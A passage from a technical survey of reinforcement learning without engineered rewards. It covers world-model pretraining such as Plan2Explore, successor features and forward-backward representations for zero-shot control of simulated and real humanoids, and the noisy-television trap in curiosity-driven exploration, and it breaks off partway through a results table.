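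Reusing the old data sometimes helps more than reusing the old behaviour. *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (2023) describes an agent that learns to predict the new reward as it practises, and labels the old data with optimistic predictions. The agent trains on this data as well as on new attempts, so it seeks out promising places in the old data even before it has visited them in the new task. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (2024) reuses both behaviour and data. It extracts short skills from the old data, then uses the same data again to learn which skill to choose. On difficult tasks with sparse rewards, this worked better than using the data only once.

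A short trial can help with the decision. Running the frozen policy on the new task for a few episodes, alongside an agent that acts at random and another that repeats random actions, shows how often each one reaches a reward. The total score can be misleading, because the policy that helped so much in the harder version of Ms. Pac-Man scored −898 by itself.

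## Reusing a learned model of the environment

An agent that explores out of curiosity can learn a world model as well as a policy. What the model learns about how the ball bounces in the paddle game still applies when the reward changes, so the agent can practise a new task inside the model before trying it in the actual environment.

### From exploration to a task policy

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, introduced the version of this method that most later work builds on. They called it Plan2Explore, and it works like this:

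1. Collect a few episodes of random actions and train a world model on them. The model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action.
2. Train an exploration policy in imagination. The policy picks actions, the model predicts where they lead, and an intrinsic reward scores each imagined step.
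3. Run this policy in the real environment, add the new experience to the data and retrain the model. Alternate between imagination and real exploration until the budget runs out.
4. Take the reward function for a task and use it to label the stored experience. Train a network to predict these rewards from latent states.
5. Train a new policy and value function in imagination, with the predicted task reward in place of the intrinsic one. Testing this policy gives the zero-shot result, because the agent has not yet practised the task for real.
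6. If some practice is possible, let the policy attempt the task, add those episodes to the data and continue training.

Step 4 works only if somebody can compute the reward for old experience. Otherwise the agent has to practise first.

The intrinsic reward in Plan2Explore is the disagreement between five small networks that each predict one step ahead. The agent can compute this disagreement from an imagined state and action, so it can seek out places it expects to be uncertain before it has ever been there. If the reward were prediction error, the agent would have to see the real outcome first, and would be drawn back to places that had already surprised it. Across eight tasks, the full method scored an average of 644 after brief practice, compared with 259 for a version that planned only one step beyond its stored experience.

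### Why a model can outlast its reward

The best action in a state depends on the reward, and so does the state's value. The probability of each next state doesn't. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, turned this into a guarantee that holds for every possible task reward between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent finds the policy that works best inside its model and then uses it in the real environment. Its regret, meaning the return it loses compared with the truly best policy, satisfies:

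regret ≤ 4γ / (1 − γ)² × ε

Here ε is the model's average error over the states and actions visited by a policy that seeks out the model's largest errors. The error for one state and action is the largest difference, over all sets of outcomes, between the model's probability and the true probability.

The regret depends on the model's error along the paths of both the truly best policy and the policy that looks best in the model. Neither path is known before the task is, but neither can have a higher average error than the path of a policy chosen to maximise that error, so making ε small limits the error on both. This is a good reason to explore where the model is inaccurate when the future task is unknown.

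The guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 39,600 and the highest possible return is 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0025. It also assumes that the latent state preserves everything relevant and that the agent can find the best policy in its model.

### How well Plan2Explore worked

Sekar and colleagues tested the method on the DeepMind Control Suite, using images as input. The maximum score is 1,000. They compared it with Dreamer trained on each task's reward from the start. The zero-shot agents explored for 3.5 million steps. In the other test, agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised each task for 150,000 steps.

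| Source of the exploration data | Zero-shot, 20 tasks | After practice, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error | 489 | 538 |
| Random actions | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of the task-trained agent's average score without any practice, and 92% with a little. It scored 433 on hopping, compared with 337 for the task-trained agent, but only 183 on walking with the four-legged robot, compared with 921. On four of the 20 tasks, a model trained on random actions did better than Plan2Explore. These results are averages of three runs.

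Another experiment tested whether curiosity is needed, since an agent with a task reward also collects data that could train a world model. Sekar and colleagues took the data from a Dreamer agent that had learned to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, and used it to train policies for running backwards and for flipping in each direction. These policies did about as well as policies trained on data from random exploration, and worse than Plan2Explore on all three new tasks. An agent that is good at one task mostly sees what that task requires, so its model gets little data that is useful for other tasks.

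### What raised the benchmark score to 93.59%

The original URLB results were especially poor when agents learned from images. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) added a world model and made several other changes, while keeping the benchmark's limits on pretraining and practice.

| Agent | Normalised return |
|---|---|
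| Without a world model or pretraining | 17.7% |
| Without a world model, pretrained on disagreement | 39.0% |
| Dreamer without pretraining | 28.2% |
| Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only the useful parts | 83.1% |
| The same, plus a planner | 88.9% |
| The same, exploring for latent Bayesian surprise instead | 93.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the world model. Pretraining added 48 percentage points with a world model and 21 without. The agents with and without a world model have different reference scores, but this matters little because dividing the scores of the agent that scored 39.0% by the Dreamer reference instead gives about 38%.

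Keeping only the useful parts means deciding separately whether to keep each network. Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and always discarded the value function. They found that a curiosity-trained value function consistently did worse than a new one. This is direct evidence that such a value function is a poor starting point, at least for an agent that can easily train a new one in imagination.

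Keeping the exploration policy helped the walker slightly and the quadruped a lot, because these robots receive some reward for almost any progress. It hurt the Jaco arm, which has to reach a small target, because the policy tended to move the arm far from its starting position and so past the target. When the researchers shrank the rewarded area, keeping the policy did even more harm.

The planner, Dyna-MPC, improves each action just before the robot takes it. It samples hundreds of five-step action sequences, most at random and a few from the policy, and uses the model to predict the return of each. The value function estimates the return after the fifth step. Dyna-MPC then samples again around the 64 best sequences and repeats this 12 times before carrying out the first action. Planning improved average performance on all three robots.

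Longer pretraining now improved performance for all three families of intrinsic reward, which it had not done reliably in the original benchmark. One likely reason is that the model learns from everything in memory, while a pretrained policy reflects only the agent's latest behaviour.

Agents still needed practice on the task to perform well. Plan2Explore agents that planned with a reward predictor but had no practice generally did poorly, though better than Dreamer after 100,000 steps of training from scratch. The pretrained model tended to do worse, relative to the fine-tuned one, on tasks where fine-tuning changed its predictions more (a correlation of −0.62). It had apparently not learned some of what those tasks required.

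### Twenty-four rewards and three kinds of world model

Keller and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They tested nine curiosity rewards, four coverage rewards and eleven control rewards, along with three ways of learning the latent state:

- DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation from the latent state, which therefore has to retain most of what the agent can see.
- NE-Dreamer predicts a learned summary of the next observation.
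- R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to a learned summary of the current observation, and discourages the numbers in it from duplicating one another.

NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer don't have to reconstruct the image, so they can ignore visual detail. In all three, the intrinsic reward affected the world model only through the experience the agent collected.

The zero-shot results depended heavily on the environment. On 25 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, agents explored for 1 million steps using body-sensor readings, and with many of the intrinsic rewards they matched agents trained on the task. In Craftax, agents explored from images for 5 million steps, and the best combination reached 51% of the score of agents trained on the task.

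Curious agents also did about as well as task-trained ones on the walker tasks from images, so images alone don't explain the gap. Unlike the walker tasks, Craftax has achievements that build on one another. To make a stone pickaxe, the player must gather wood, build a table, make a wooden pickaxe and mine stone. A model that is wrong about any of these steps can mislead the policy about all the later ones.

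Results in the robot kitchen were also mixed. A simulated arm explored for 1 million steps, and the researchers then tested it on six tasks in the same kitchen. An agent that had explored with RND succeeded at the microwave task every time. None of the 24 rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only ProtoRL led to any success with the bottom burner, 20% of the time.

Curiosity was the strongest family overall. Keller and colleagues ranked the 24 rewards in six settings, with 0 for the worst and 100 for the best, then averaged the four best members of each family on the world model that suited them best. Curiosity scored 83, coverage 65 and control 53. This method favours larger families, because curiosity's score leaves out its five weakest members while all four coverage rewards count. Control came last despite having eleven members, so its low score is more convincing than the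 gap between curiosity and coverage. Another limitation is that four of the six settings used the walker.

No single reward or world model was best in every setting. DreamerV3 was generally best for zero-shot control, but control rewards did better in Craftax with the other two world models. R2-Dreamer was often a good choice for the walker with body sensors. When the walker practised running, pretraining with RND gave the highest return after 200,000 steps, while pretraining with ICM reduced the practice needed the most, so the best choice could depend on whether the aim is a high score or fewer attempts.

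### Practising in Craftax

The researchers also measured how much the pretrained model helped once the agent could practise the task. They kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy, value function and reward predictor with new ones. They trained these briefly in imagination, then let the agent practise with the task reward while the world model continued to learn.

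After 500,000 steps in Craftax, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps, roughly six times as many, to reach 15.8. Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up works well here because its two kinds of novelty complement the model's short memory.

The comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of pretraining. Counting them, the pretrained agent used 5.5 million steps to reach a score that takes 3.11 million without pretraining. If pretraining saved as many steps on every later task, the pretrained agent would have used fewer steps in total by the end of the second task, but the Craftax experiment has only one task. The 3.11 million figure is also approximate, because the researchers chose actions differently when measuring the two agents.

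The pretrained agent also benefited from its stored experience, because its new reward predictor could learn from achievements the agent had already reached by chance. The agent trained from scratch had to find every reward during practice. The result therefore shows the combined value of the model and its data.

### When more imagination makes adaptation worse

Training in imagination uses no real steps, so an agent could do a lot of it before practice begins. Keller and colleagues compared 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates, averaging results across the seven best intrinsic rewards.

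| Updates in imagination | Walker from images | Craftax from images |
|---|---|---|
| From 5,000 to 50,000 | Better before and after practice | Better before practice, worse after it |
| From 50,000 to 500,000 | Better before and after practice | No better before practice, much worse after it |

They attribute this to the Craftax model predicting familiar situations well but the steps needed for further progress poorly. More training makes the policy better at using what the model has learned and more reliant on it.

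*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes a related problem in Dreamer, where a policy trained only in imagination exploits the model's errors. *Rollback* (2026) points out that as a policy improves, it drifts towards the states that the model's data cover least. Both recommend collecting real experience as the policy changes, to correct the model's errors.

But Keller and colleagues' agents also practised in the environment itself, and their models kept learning. Whether practice corrects a model's mistake may depend on the kind of mistake. If the model predicts too much reward somewhere, the agent goes there, finds less and updates the model. If it predicts too little, the agent may never go there, so the mistake remains. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that making a stone pickaxe will fail. After a little imagined training, the policy might still try it in one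 episode out of 10, but after much more, in only one out of 1,000. In 200 episodes of practice, the policy would try it about 20 times in the first case and probably never in the second.

Keller and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly. The 500,000-update condition also differs because its policy had trained throughout exploration, while the world model was still changing. Practice already helped less after 50,000 updates than after 5,000, and this comparison is cleaner because both policies started fresh on a finished model. A practical precaution is to save the task policy at several points during imagined training and give each copy a short period of real practice, because the copy that scores best before practice may not be the best one to start from.

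### When the environment changes too

Most of these experiments change the reward but keep the environment the same. Rajeswar and colleagues call this a main limitation of URLB because it makes the benchmark easier for agents with a world model. The tests also reset the environment and give the agent a clear switch from exploration to the task. Meinert and colleagues set a harder standard, which requires the agent to use its knowledge within one uninterrupted lifetime, with no outside signal that the task has changed.

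Rajeswar and colleagues also went beyond the benchmark by pretraining a walker and a quadruped in the normal simulator, then training them further with delayed actions, random noise and limbs of different lengths. The pretrained agents still did better than agents trained from scratch for the same 100,000 steps. With mild or moderate changes, the pretrained quadruped also did better than an agent trained on the altered robot for 1 million steps.

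Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, instead tested their agent in a new place. The agent first drove around one town in the driving simulator CARLA for 500,000 steps, with disagreement as its only reward. They then froze the agent and tested it on set routes in a second town. After that, they trained it on each of two tasks for 10,000 steps in the first town, with the world model still frozen. For comparison, they trained a Dreamer agent on each task for 510,000 steps in the first town. The table shows how often each agent finished a route in the second town without a crash or a lane violation.

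| Agent | No practice | After lane-following practice | After collision-avoidance practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on disagreement | 73% | 94% | 95% |
| Pretrained on RND | 56% | 95% | 89% |
| Pretrained on ICM | 49% | 80% | 85% |
| Dreamer, with the task reward throughout | Not tested | 89% | 88% |

In the first town, the task-trained agent scored 100% at lane following, against 98% for the disagreement agent, so its performance fell more after the move.

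The setup probably helped the car learn to drive. Episodes ended whenever the car crashed, left the road or crossed a lane marking, and the world model learned to predict these endings. In the published formulas, the disagreement reward is never negative, so the car would have kept collecting it by staying in lane. The ICM and RND rewards have their running average subtracted, which removes most of this incentive to prolong the episode. This may partly explain disagreement's lead before practice. The car also received images that coloured every object by category, such as road or vehicle, which makes different towns look more alike.

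Another approach is to vary the environment during pretraining. Rigter and colleagues let an agent explore many versions of each environment, favouring those where the learned model's estimated error was highest. They then trained task policies on experience simulated by the model and tested them in versions outside the training range. In a task that involved pushing coloured blocks, with one more block than the agent had ever seen, the policies scored 0.53, against 0.33 with randomly chosen training environments. On steeper ground, a simulated walker scored 660, against 603.

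A model may predict poorly in a new place even when the rules stay the same. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained models in one room of a four-room world and measured their predictions in the other three. When the models received the agent's position and direction, their errors grew in the new rooms, especially where the coordinates lay far outside the training range. When they received distances to nearby obstacles instead, the errors were much more stable. A wall one step ahead blocks the agent in every room, whereas learning that position 5 is blocked does not help a model predict what happens at position 15. Distances were an easy case because they hardly change when a room moves. The features that one of the models learned did not reliably solve the problem.

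## Computing a policy for a new reward without further training

An agent with a world model can practise a new task inside the model, but it still has to train a new policy for every new reward. In another family of methods, the agent learns many policies at once during pretraining, before anyone chooses a task, and learns to predict which states each one leads to. When a person specifies a reward, a short calculation selects one of these policies, and the agent can use it straight away.

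### Successor features

The value of a state depends on where the policy will take the agent and how much reward it will find there. If only the reward changes, what the agent has learned about where a policy leads is still correct. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps these two parts separate, building on Peter Dayan's "successor representation".

Suppose a list of features φ(s) describes each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where w holds the weights. A policy's successor features are the features it can expect to encounter from state s onwards, with later ones discounted:

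ψ(s) = E[φ(sₜ) + γφ(sₜ₊₁) + γ²φ(sₜ₊₂) + …], with sₜ = s

The value of the policy is then the same weighted sum, ψ(s)ᵀw. The agent learns ψ once for each policy and can reuse it for any weights.

For example, take three rooms in a row, with the agent starting in the middle one. Two features describe each room.

| Room | Brightness | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 |

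With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes right and stays there spends one step in the middle room and then 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 discounted steps in the right room. Its successor features are 1 × (1, 0) + 9 × (0, 1) = (1, 9). They are (19, 0) for going left and staying there, and (10, 0) for staying in the middle.

A designer sets a reward of 0.2 for each unit of brightness and 1 for food. Going right is worth 0.2 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 9.2, going left 3.8 and staying 2, so the agent goes right. If the designer raises the reward for brightness to 1, going left is worth 19 and the other two policies 10 each, so the agent switches to the left room without any new learning.

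The method fails if the features cannot express the reward. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in the middle room and 0 elsewhere. No weights on brightness and food can produce this reward. The closest fit, by least squares, is 0.2 for brightness and 0 for food. With these weights, the left room has the highest estimated reward, so the agent leaves the middle room.

An agent also needs more than three policies to choose from. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes a version in which a single network learns the successor features ψ(s, a, z) of a family of policies, each with its own vector z. The policy for z always takes the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz. When given a reward, the agent fits the weights w on stored states and uses the policy for z = w. If training is perfect, this policy is optimal for every reward that is a weighted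 sum of the features. Someone still has to choose the features or a method for learning them.

### Forward-backward representations

Giving each room its own feature, equal to 1 in that room and 0 elsewhere, covers every reward. The successor features then count discounted visits to each room. For going right they are (0, 1, 9), and the discounted return for any reward is a weighted sum of the three counts. A robot or a video game has too many states for this, so *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) compresses the visit counts instead.

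Let M(s, a, s′) be the discounted time that the policy for z will spend in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The forward-backward method, or FB, approximates this with two networks, each of which outputs d numbers:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward network F summarises the future from a state and action, the backward network B summarises how to reach a state, and ρ(s′) is the share of the stored data that consists of s′. The expected return from an action is the time spent in each state multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states. Substituting the approximation gives:

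return ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ zᵣ, where zᵣ = average of r(s)B(s) over the stored states

The reward function enters the calculation only through the task vector zᵣ, which has d numbers. The agent sets z = zᵣ and takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz. If the approximation is exact, this score is the true return from taking action a in state s and then following the same policy. The policy is then optimal, because it always takes the best action according to its own true returns.

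In the three rooms, let B be (1, 0, 0) for the left room, (0, 1, 0) for the middle and (0, 0, 1) for the right. Suppose each room makes up a third of the data. If the reward is 1 in the left room and 2 in the right, then z = (1/3, 0, 2/3), and the best policy goes right from every room. If the agent moves right from the middle, the visit counts are (0, 1, 9). Dividing by ρ gives F = (0, 3, 27), and Fᵀz = 18, which equals 9 discounted steps with a reward of 2 each. If the agent first moves left and then follows the policy back, the counts are (0.9, 1.81, 7.29) and the score is 15.48, so the agent moves right.

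Training uses bootstrapping, but with visits in place of rewards. One update works like this:

1. Take a stored transition in which action a led from s to s₁, an unrelated stored state s′, and a random z.
2. Find the action a₁ that the policy for z would take in s₁.
3. Move F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) towards γF(s₁, a₁, z)ᵀB(s′), since a state that is easy to reach from s₁ is also easy to reach from s.
4. Raise the prediction for the state that the agent actually visited.

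None of these steps needs a task reward. Every transition shows which state the agent reached, so it is informative even if no task would reward it.

### What a finite dimension loses

Touati and Ollivier prove that in a finite world, exact networks F and B exist if d is large enough. Their proof needs d to be roughly the number of state-action pairs. In a continuous world, an exact solution generally needs infinitely many dimensions. For smaller d, they prove that if the average error of FᵀB over the stored data is at most ε and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy's return is within 3ε / (1 − γ) of the best possible. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 300ε and the highest possible return is 100, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 1/3. The quantity that FᵀB estimates also averages 100, so the average error must be below about 0.3% of that average.

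A task vector with d numbers cannot distinguish all rewards. FB treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero everywhere, so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies. The approximation tends to preserve broad patterns and blur local detail. Touati and Ollivier found that, with d = 25, their agent in a four-room maze often stopped right next to its goal instead of reaching it. The blurring was much weaker with d = 75.

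A few well-chosen features can serve many tasks. On a ring of 12 positions, where the agent can step either way, the sine and cosine of the agent's angle are enough to give an optimal route to any position, so the agent doesn't need a separate feature for each of the 12 goals. The same two features work for a ring of any size.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent had to reach any of 148 positions on the screen without meeting a monster. FB improved as d increased, and at its best it matched an agent trained specifically to reach goals. These results come from three runs. The researchers also combined tasks. To make the agent reach one place while avoiding another, they subtracted a multiple of B for the forbidden place from B for the goal. To make it reach the nearer of two goals, they added the B vectors for both goals. The researchers show example routes for these combined tasks but no success rates.

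For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, B received only the player's position instead of the whole screen. This is sensible if all future rewards will depend on position, but it means the designer already knew something about the tasks.

### How well it works on curiosity-driven data

The best test for an unlabelled environment comes from Touati and colleagues, who trained FB on data that other agents had collected without a task reward while exploring with RND, ProtoRL and APS, a method that combines coverage with skills. They then tested FB on 13 tasks with a simulated walker, a cheetah, a quadruped and a maze. They specified each task with 10,000 stored states labelled with their rewards, except in the maze, where they gave the agent the goal itself. They used ten random seeds for every combination.

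In a comparison with successor features built on ten kinds of basic features, FB reached on average 81% of the score of TD3, a standard learning algorithm trained on the same stored data with the task's rewards. With the RND data, FB reached 85%. Successor features reached 74% with the best basic features, which change slowly from one moment to the next but differ between distant states.

The other features were unreliable. Inverse-dynamics features, as used in ICM, worked for the walker and cheetah but failed in the maze. The maze's coordinates also failed. They describe the agent's position perfectly, but they are poor features for expressing rewards. A weighted sum of coordinates can reward going further left or up, but not reaching a point in the middle.

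The percentages measure how well FB uses its data, not how good the data is. With the ProtoRL data, even the reference agent did badly on the quadruped, so FB could score a high percentage there while the quadruped still walked poorly. All the environments were deterministic.

Touati and colleagues also question earlier work because some agents described as unsupervised, including ones trained with DIAYN and APS, received episode-end signals. Without these signals, the agents' results dropped sharply.

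### What human motion data adds

Researchers have since applied FB to humanoids to build a "behavioural foundation model", a single pretrained policy that a person can prompt with a reward, a pose or a recorded movement. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) introduced one such model, Meta Motivo, in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. It controls a simulated human body with 69 action values at each step.

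The agent practised in the simulator for 30 million steps without a task reward, but it also had 29 hours of human motion recordings, which contain body positions but no actions. The system converts a stretch of recorded movement into a task vector by averaging B over its states. It adds an adversarial imitation reward to the usual FB training, and the policy for this vector earns that reward by visiting states like those in the recording.

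Tirinzoni and colleagues tested Meta Motivo on 45 rewards, 50 poses and 990 recordings left out of training. They also trained plain FB and METRA, the skill method that rewards distance travelled, without the imitation reward.

| Agent | Average return on rewards | Poses reached | New motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate agent for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
| Meta Motivo | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
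| FB without imitation | 24.5 | 0% | 0% |
| METRA without imitation | 6.4 | 0% | 0% |

Meta Motivo reached 61% of the specialists' score on rewards, and a larger version with 288 million parameters reached 72%. The comparison slightly understates Meta Motivo's performance because the specialists' scores on rewards and poses are the best of five runs, while Meta Motivo's are averages.

Without imitation, FB learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. METRA's agent fell over and lay still in different positions, which satisfied its objective because the positions were far apart in its learned features. The agent did learn to move around when the researchers restricted these features to the velocity of the pelvis, but that restriction gave it a hint about which behaviour matters.

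The recordings also helped by supplying a human starting pose for about 80% of Meta Motivo's training episodes. The rest began with a fall. The agents without imitation appear to have trained with the same starting positions, so starting upright was not enough to produce useful behaviour.

These results do not rule out replacing human data with curiosity on a humanoid, because the researchers tested plain FB there only with random noise added to its actions, not with RND or disagreement. They did compare these exploration methods on a much simpler body, the two-legged walker, using 42 new reward tasks and ten runs per method. Scores are fractions of what an expert agent achieves on each task.

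| Training | Data from outside | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FB exploring for itself | None | 0.19 |
| FB on stored data | RND exploration | 0.52 |
| FB on stored data | RND exploration and expert attempts | 0.60 |
| FB with imitation, as in Meta Motivo | Expert attempts | 0.71 |

Curiosity-driven data raised FB's score on the walker from 0.19 to 0.52, so much of its initial weakness there came from lacking such data. The expert attempts raised the score further, but they came from agents trained with rewards on related tasks and poses, so the last two rows don't measure learning from an unlabelled environment.

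Human recordings also determine how the agent carries out a task. When the researchers rewarded only high speed, Meta Motivo ran forwards, probably because most people in the recordings did. Fifty people compared videos of Meta Motivo and TD3 on the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%, but judged the two about equally successful. Dependence on the recordings also means that the agent struggles with movements very different from those recorded, especially movements on the ground. It cannot handle objects or navigate, because it receives information only about its own body.

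### From simulation to a real humanoid

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, used a similar method to control a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained the policy in simulation, varying the robot's mass, friction and other properties so that the policy would work on the real robot. They used 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long, and added hand-written penalties for unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit.

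The robot walked at requested speeds, raised its arms, sat and crouched, all with one network and no further training. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms raised. It also kept its balance after kicks and stood up after being pulled to the ground. The evidence from the real robot is mostly qualitative, consisting of pictures and demonstrations of selected tasks.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable policy with an idealised one that received the full state of a body whose properties never varied. The deployable policy did 2% worse at following movements, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse on rewards. The way the task vector was calculated may explain part of the drop on rewards. Each calculation used a random sample of stored states, and when the reward was for standing still, a few of the samples produced very poor policies.

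When the selected policy is not good enough, the agent can search for a better task vector without changing the networks. While balancing on one leg with an extra 4 kg on its torso, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds. The researchers tried different vectors in simulation, and the best one let the robot balance for more than 15 seconds. The search involves a small amount of practice on the task, so the improved result is no longer zero-shot.

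The four main studies differ in how much guidance came with the experience.

| Study | Where the experience came from | Guidance beyond the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Touati and Ollivier | Random actions or the agent's own policies | In Ms. Pac-Man, B received only the position |
| Touati and colleagues | Agents exploring without a task reward | Little before the test |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues | The agent's own practice | 29 hours of human motion, also used as starting poses |
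| Li and colleagues | The agent's own practice | 40 long motion recordings and safety penalties |

### Work on FB's weak points in 2026

One weakness is that the training is circular. F predicts the future under the policy for z, but F also defines that policy, so every update to F changes what it should predict. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a "one-step" version. Its networks have a stable target because they predict the future under the fixed policy that collected the data. The method then derives new policies from these predictions. However, improving on the original policy only once may still leave the result far from optimal, for example if the original policy rarely gets past the first obstacle.

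Even with good networks, the calculated vector may not select the best policy in the family. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) therefore argues for adding an adaptation step that searches among the policies, much as Li and colleagues did for the robot with the extra weight. Two other papers address the stage before the reward is known. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) studies which tasks to sample during training, and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how an FB agent should explore. Exploration matters more for unlabelled environments, given how badly plain FB explored with the humanoid.

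FB also assumes that the objective is a sum of rewards for individual states. ROVER's objective of spending equal time everywhere does not have this form, because the benefit of visiting a room depends on how much time the agent spends in the others. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends FB to such objectives. It describes a case where exact FB networks exist but may not produce the best policy, which is to choose every action equally often.

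### What a person has to provide

The calculation needs a task in one of three forms:

- For a reward that a program can compute, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over stored states.
- For a goal, such as a pose or a position, the task vector is B of the goal state.
- For a demonstration, the agent averages B over the states in it. To follow a long movement, it recalculates this average over a short stretch ahead at each step.

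The first form can be quick. Meta Motivo needs about 12 seconds to compute a new reward on its stored states, find the task vector and act for 300 steps. But the reward has to depend on information in the stored states. Some of Meta Motivo's test rewards included a penalty for forceful actions, but this penalty could not affect the task vector because B receives only states. The agent had to rely on its imitation of human movement to avoid such actions.

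Rare rewards are a problem even when a program can compute them. If one stored state in 100,000 earns a reward, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and the task vector is then zero. Meta Motivo samples 100,000 states and gives much more weight to those with high rewards. The researchers found that this works better than the standard calculation. Weighting cannot help if the sample contains no rewarded state, so a person who can describe such a state does better to provide it as a goal.

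If the agent can observe the reward only by acting, it first has to explore again. Touati and Ollivier point out that the average must use the same mix of states as the original training, or correct for the difference. Otherwise, an agent that now visits only one part of the environment would give that part too much weight.

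## Where a generic reward function stops being enough

Every method of transferring behaviour learned without engineered rewards to a task starts from experience that the agent collected with only an intrinsic reward. That reward can lead the agent to spend nearly all its time on something useless, such as watching a television, the standard example.

### The noisy television

Suppose a television in a maze has ten channels, and pressing a button switches to one of them at random. The features represent the channel with ten numbers, 1 for the channel showing and 0 for the other nine. A forward model can do no better than predict 0.1 for each. Whichever channel comes up, the model is wrong by 0.9 on one number and by 0.1 on the other nine, so the squared error stays at 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.9 however long the model trains.

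An agent with this reward gains by leaving the television only if it can get more than 0.9 per step elsewhere, counting the steps it takes to get there. As the model learns the rest of the maze, fewer places give that much reward, and eventually none do.

Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model that is too simple or an incomplete view of the environment can have the same effect as true randomness. For example, a television that follows a fixed schedule is effectively random to an agent with no clock.

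They tested the idea by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal every time. The agents also received a reward at the goal, and with curiosity alone they would have had even less incentive to leave the television.

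Burda and colleagues had not noticed this problem in their games, but at least one Atari game, Bank Heist, has such a trap. The player drives a car through mazes, robbing banks, and the game moves the banks to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found that a curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks nor the explosions. This raised its score, since a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the car covered much less of the maze.

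### What the remedies leave unsolved

Inverse-dynamics features leave out whatever doesn't help to identify the agent's last action, so they can exclude a television that flickers by itself. If the agent has the remote control, though, a new channel is evidence that the agent pressed the button. Training then favours features that include the channel, and the prediction error returns.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* by adding an action that replaced the next frame with a random photograph. Both inverse-dynamics curiosity and RND were vulnerable. RND's reward for each photograph fades, but with enough different photographs the agent can always find another unfamiliar one.

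Their own remedy is to predict the randomness and subtract it. The forward model has a second output, σ², which estimates how much each number varies unpredictably. Apart from a constant scale, the reward is:

r = Σⱼ (errorⱼ² − η σⱼ²)

Each channel number is 1 with probability 0.1, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The ten variances add up to 0.9, and with η = 1 the average reward from the television is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. In grid worlds with four or six rooms, a television that the agent could switch on barely affected the exploration of agents trained with this reward, while agents trained on plain prediction error visited far fewer states.

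The variance estimate is the weak point because it is least reliable in places unlike those the agent has seen. If the network treats an unfamiliar place as random, the agent loses its reason to go there. The weight η also matters. It was 2 in the Mario and Space Invaders experiments, which would make the reward for each press of the button −0.9. An agent with that setting has a reason to avoid all randomness, even when a later task involves rolling dice.

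Schmidhuber's proposal from 1991, rewarding improvement in the predictions, deals with the television more directly. The difficulty is measuring improvement at every step. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train a second network g to estimate the logarithm of the error that the forward model would have made before its latest update. The reward is:

r = g(s, a) − log(current error)

If the error in a new corridor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is log 2 = 0.69. At the television, the error is 0.9 before and after the update, so the reward is zero. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed noise, the paper proves that the ideal form of this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. The size of the reward is a less reliable guide, because the proof shows only that the reward is at least proportional to the information gained, so a large reward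 could come with a small gain.

Hou and colleagues compared this reward with others in a version of Mountain Car with an extra control. Using the control froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 bins that the agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
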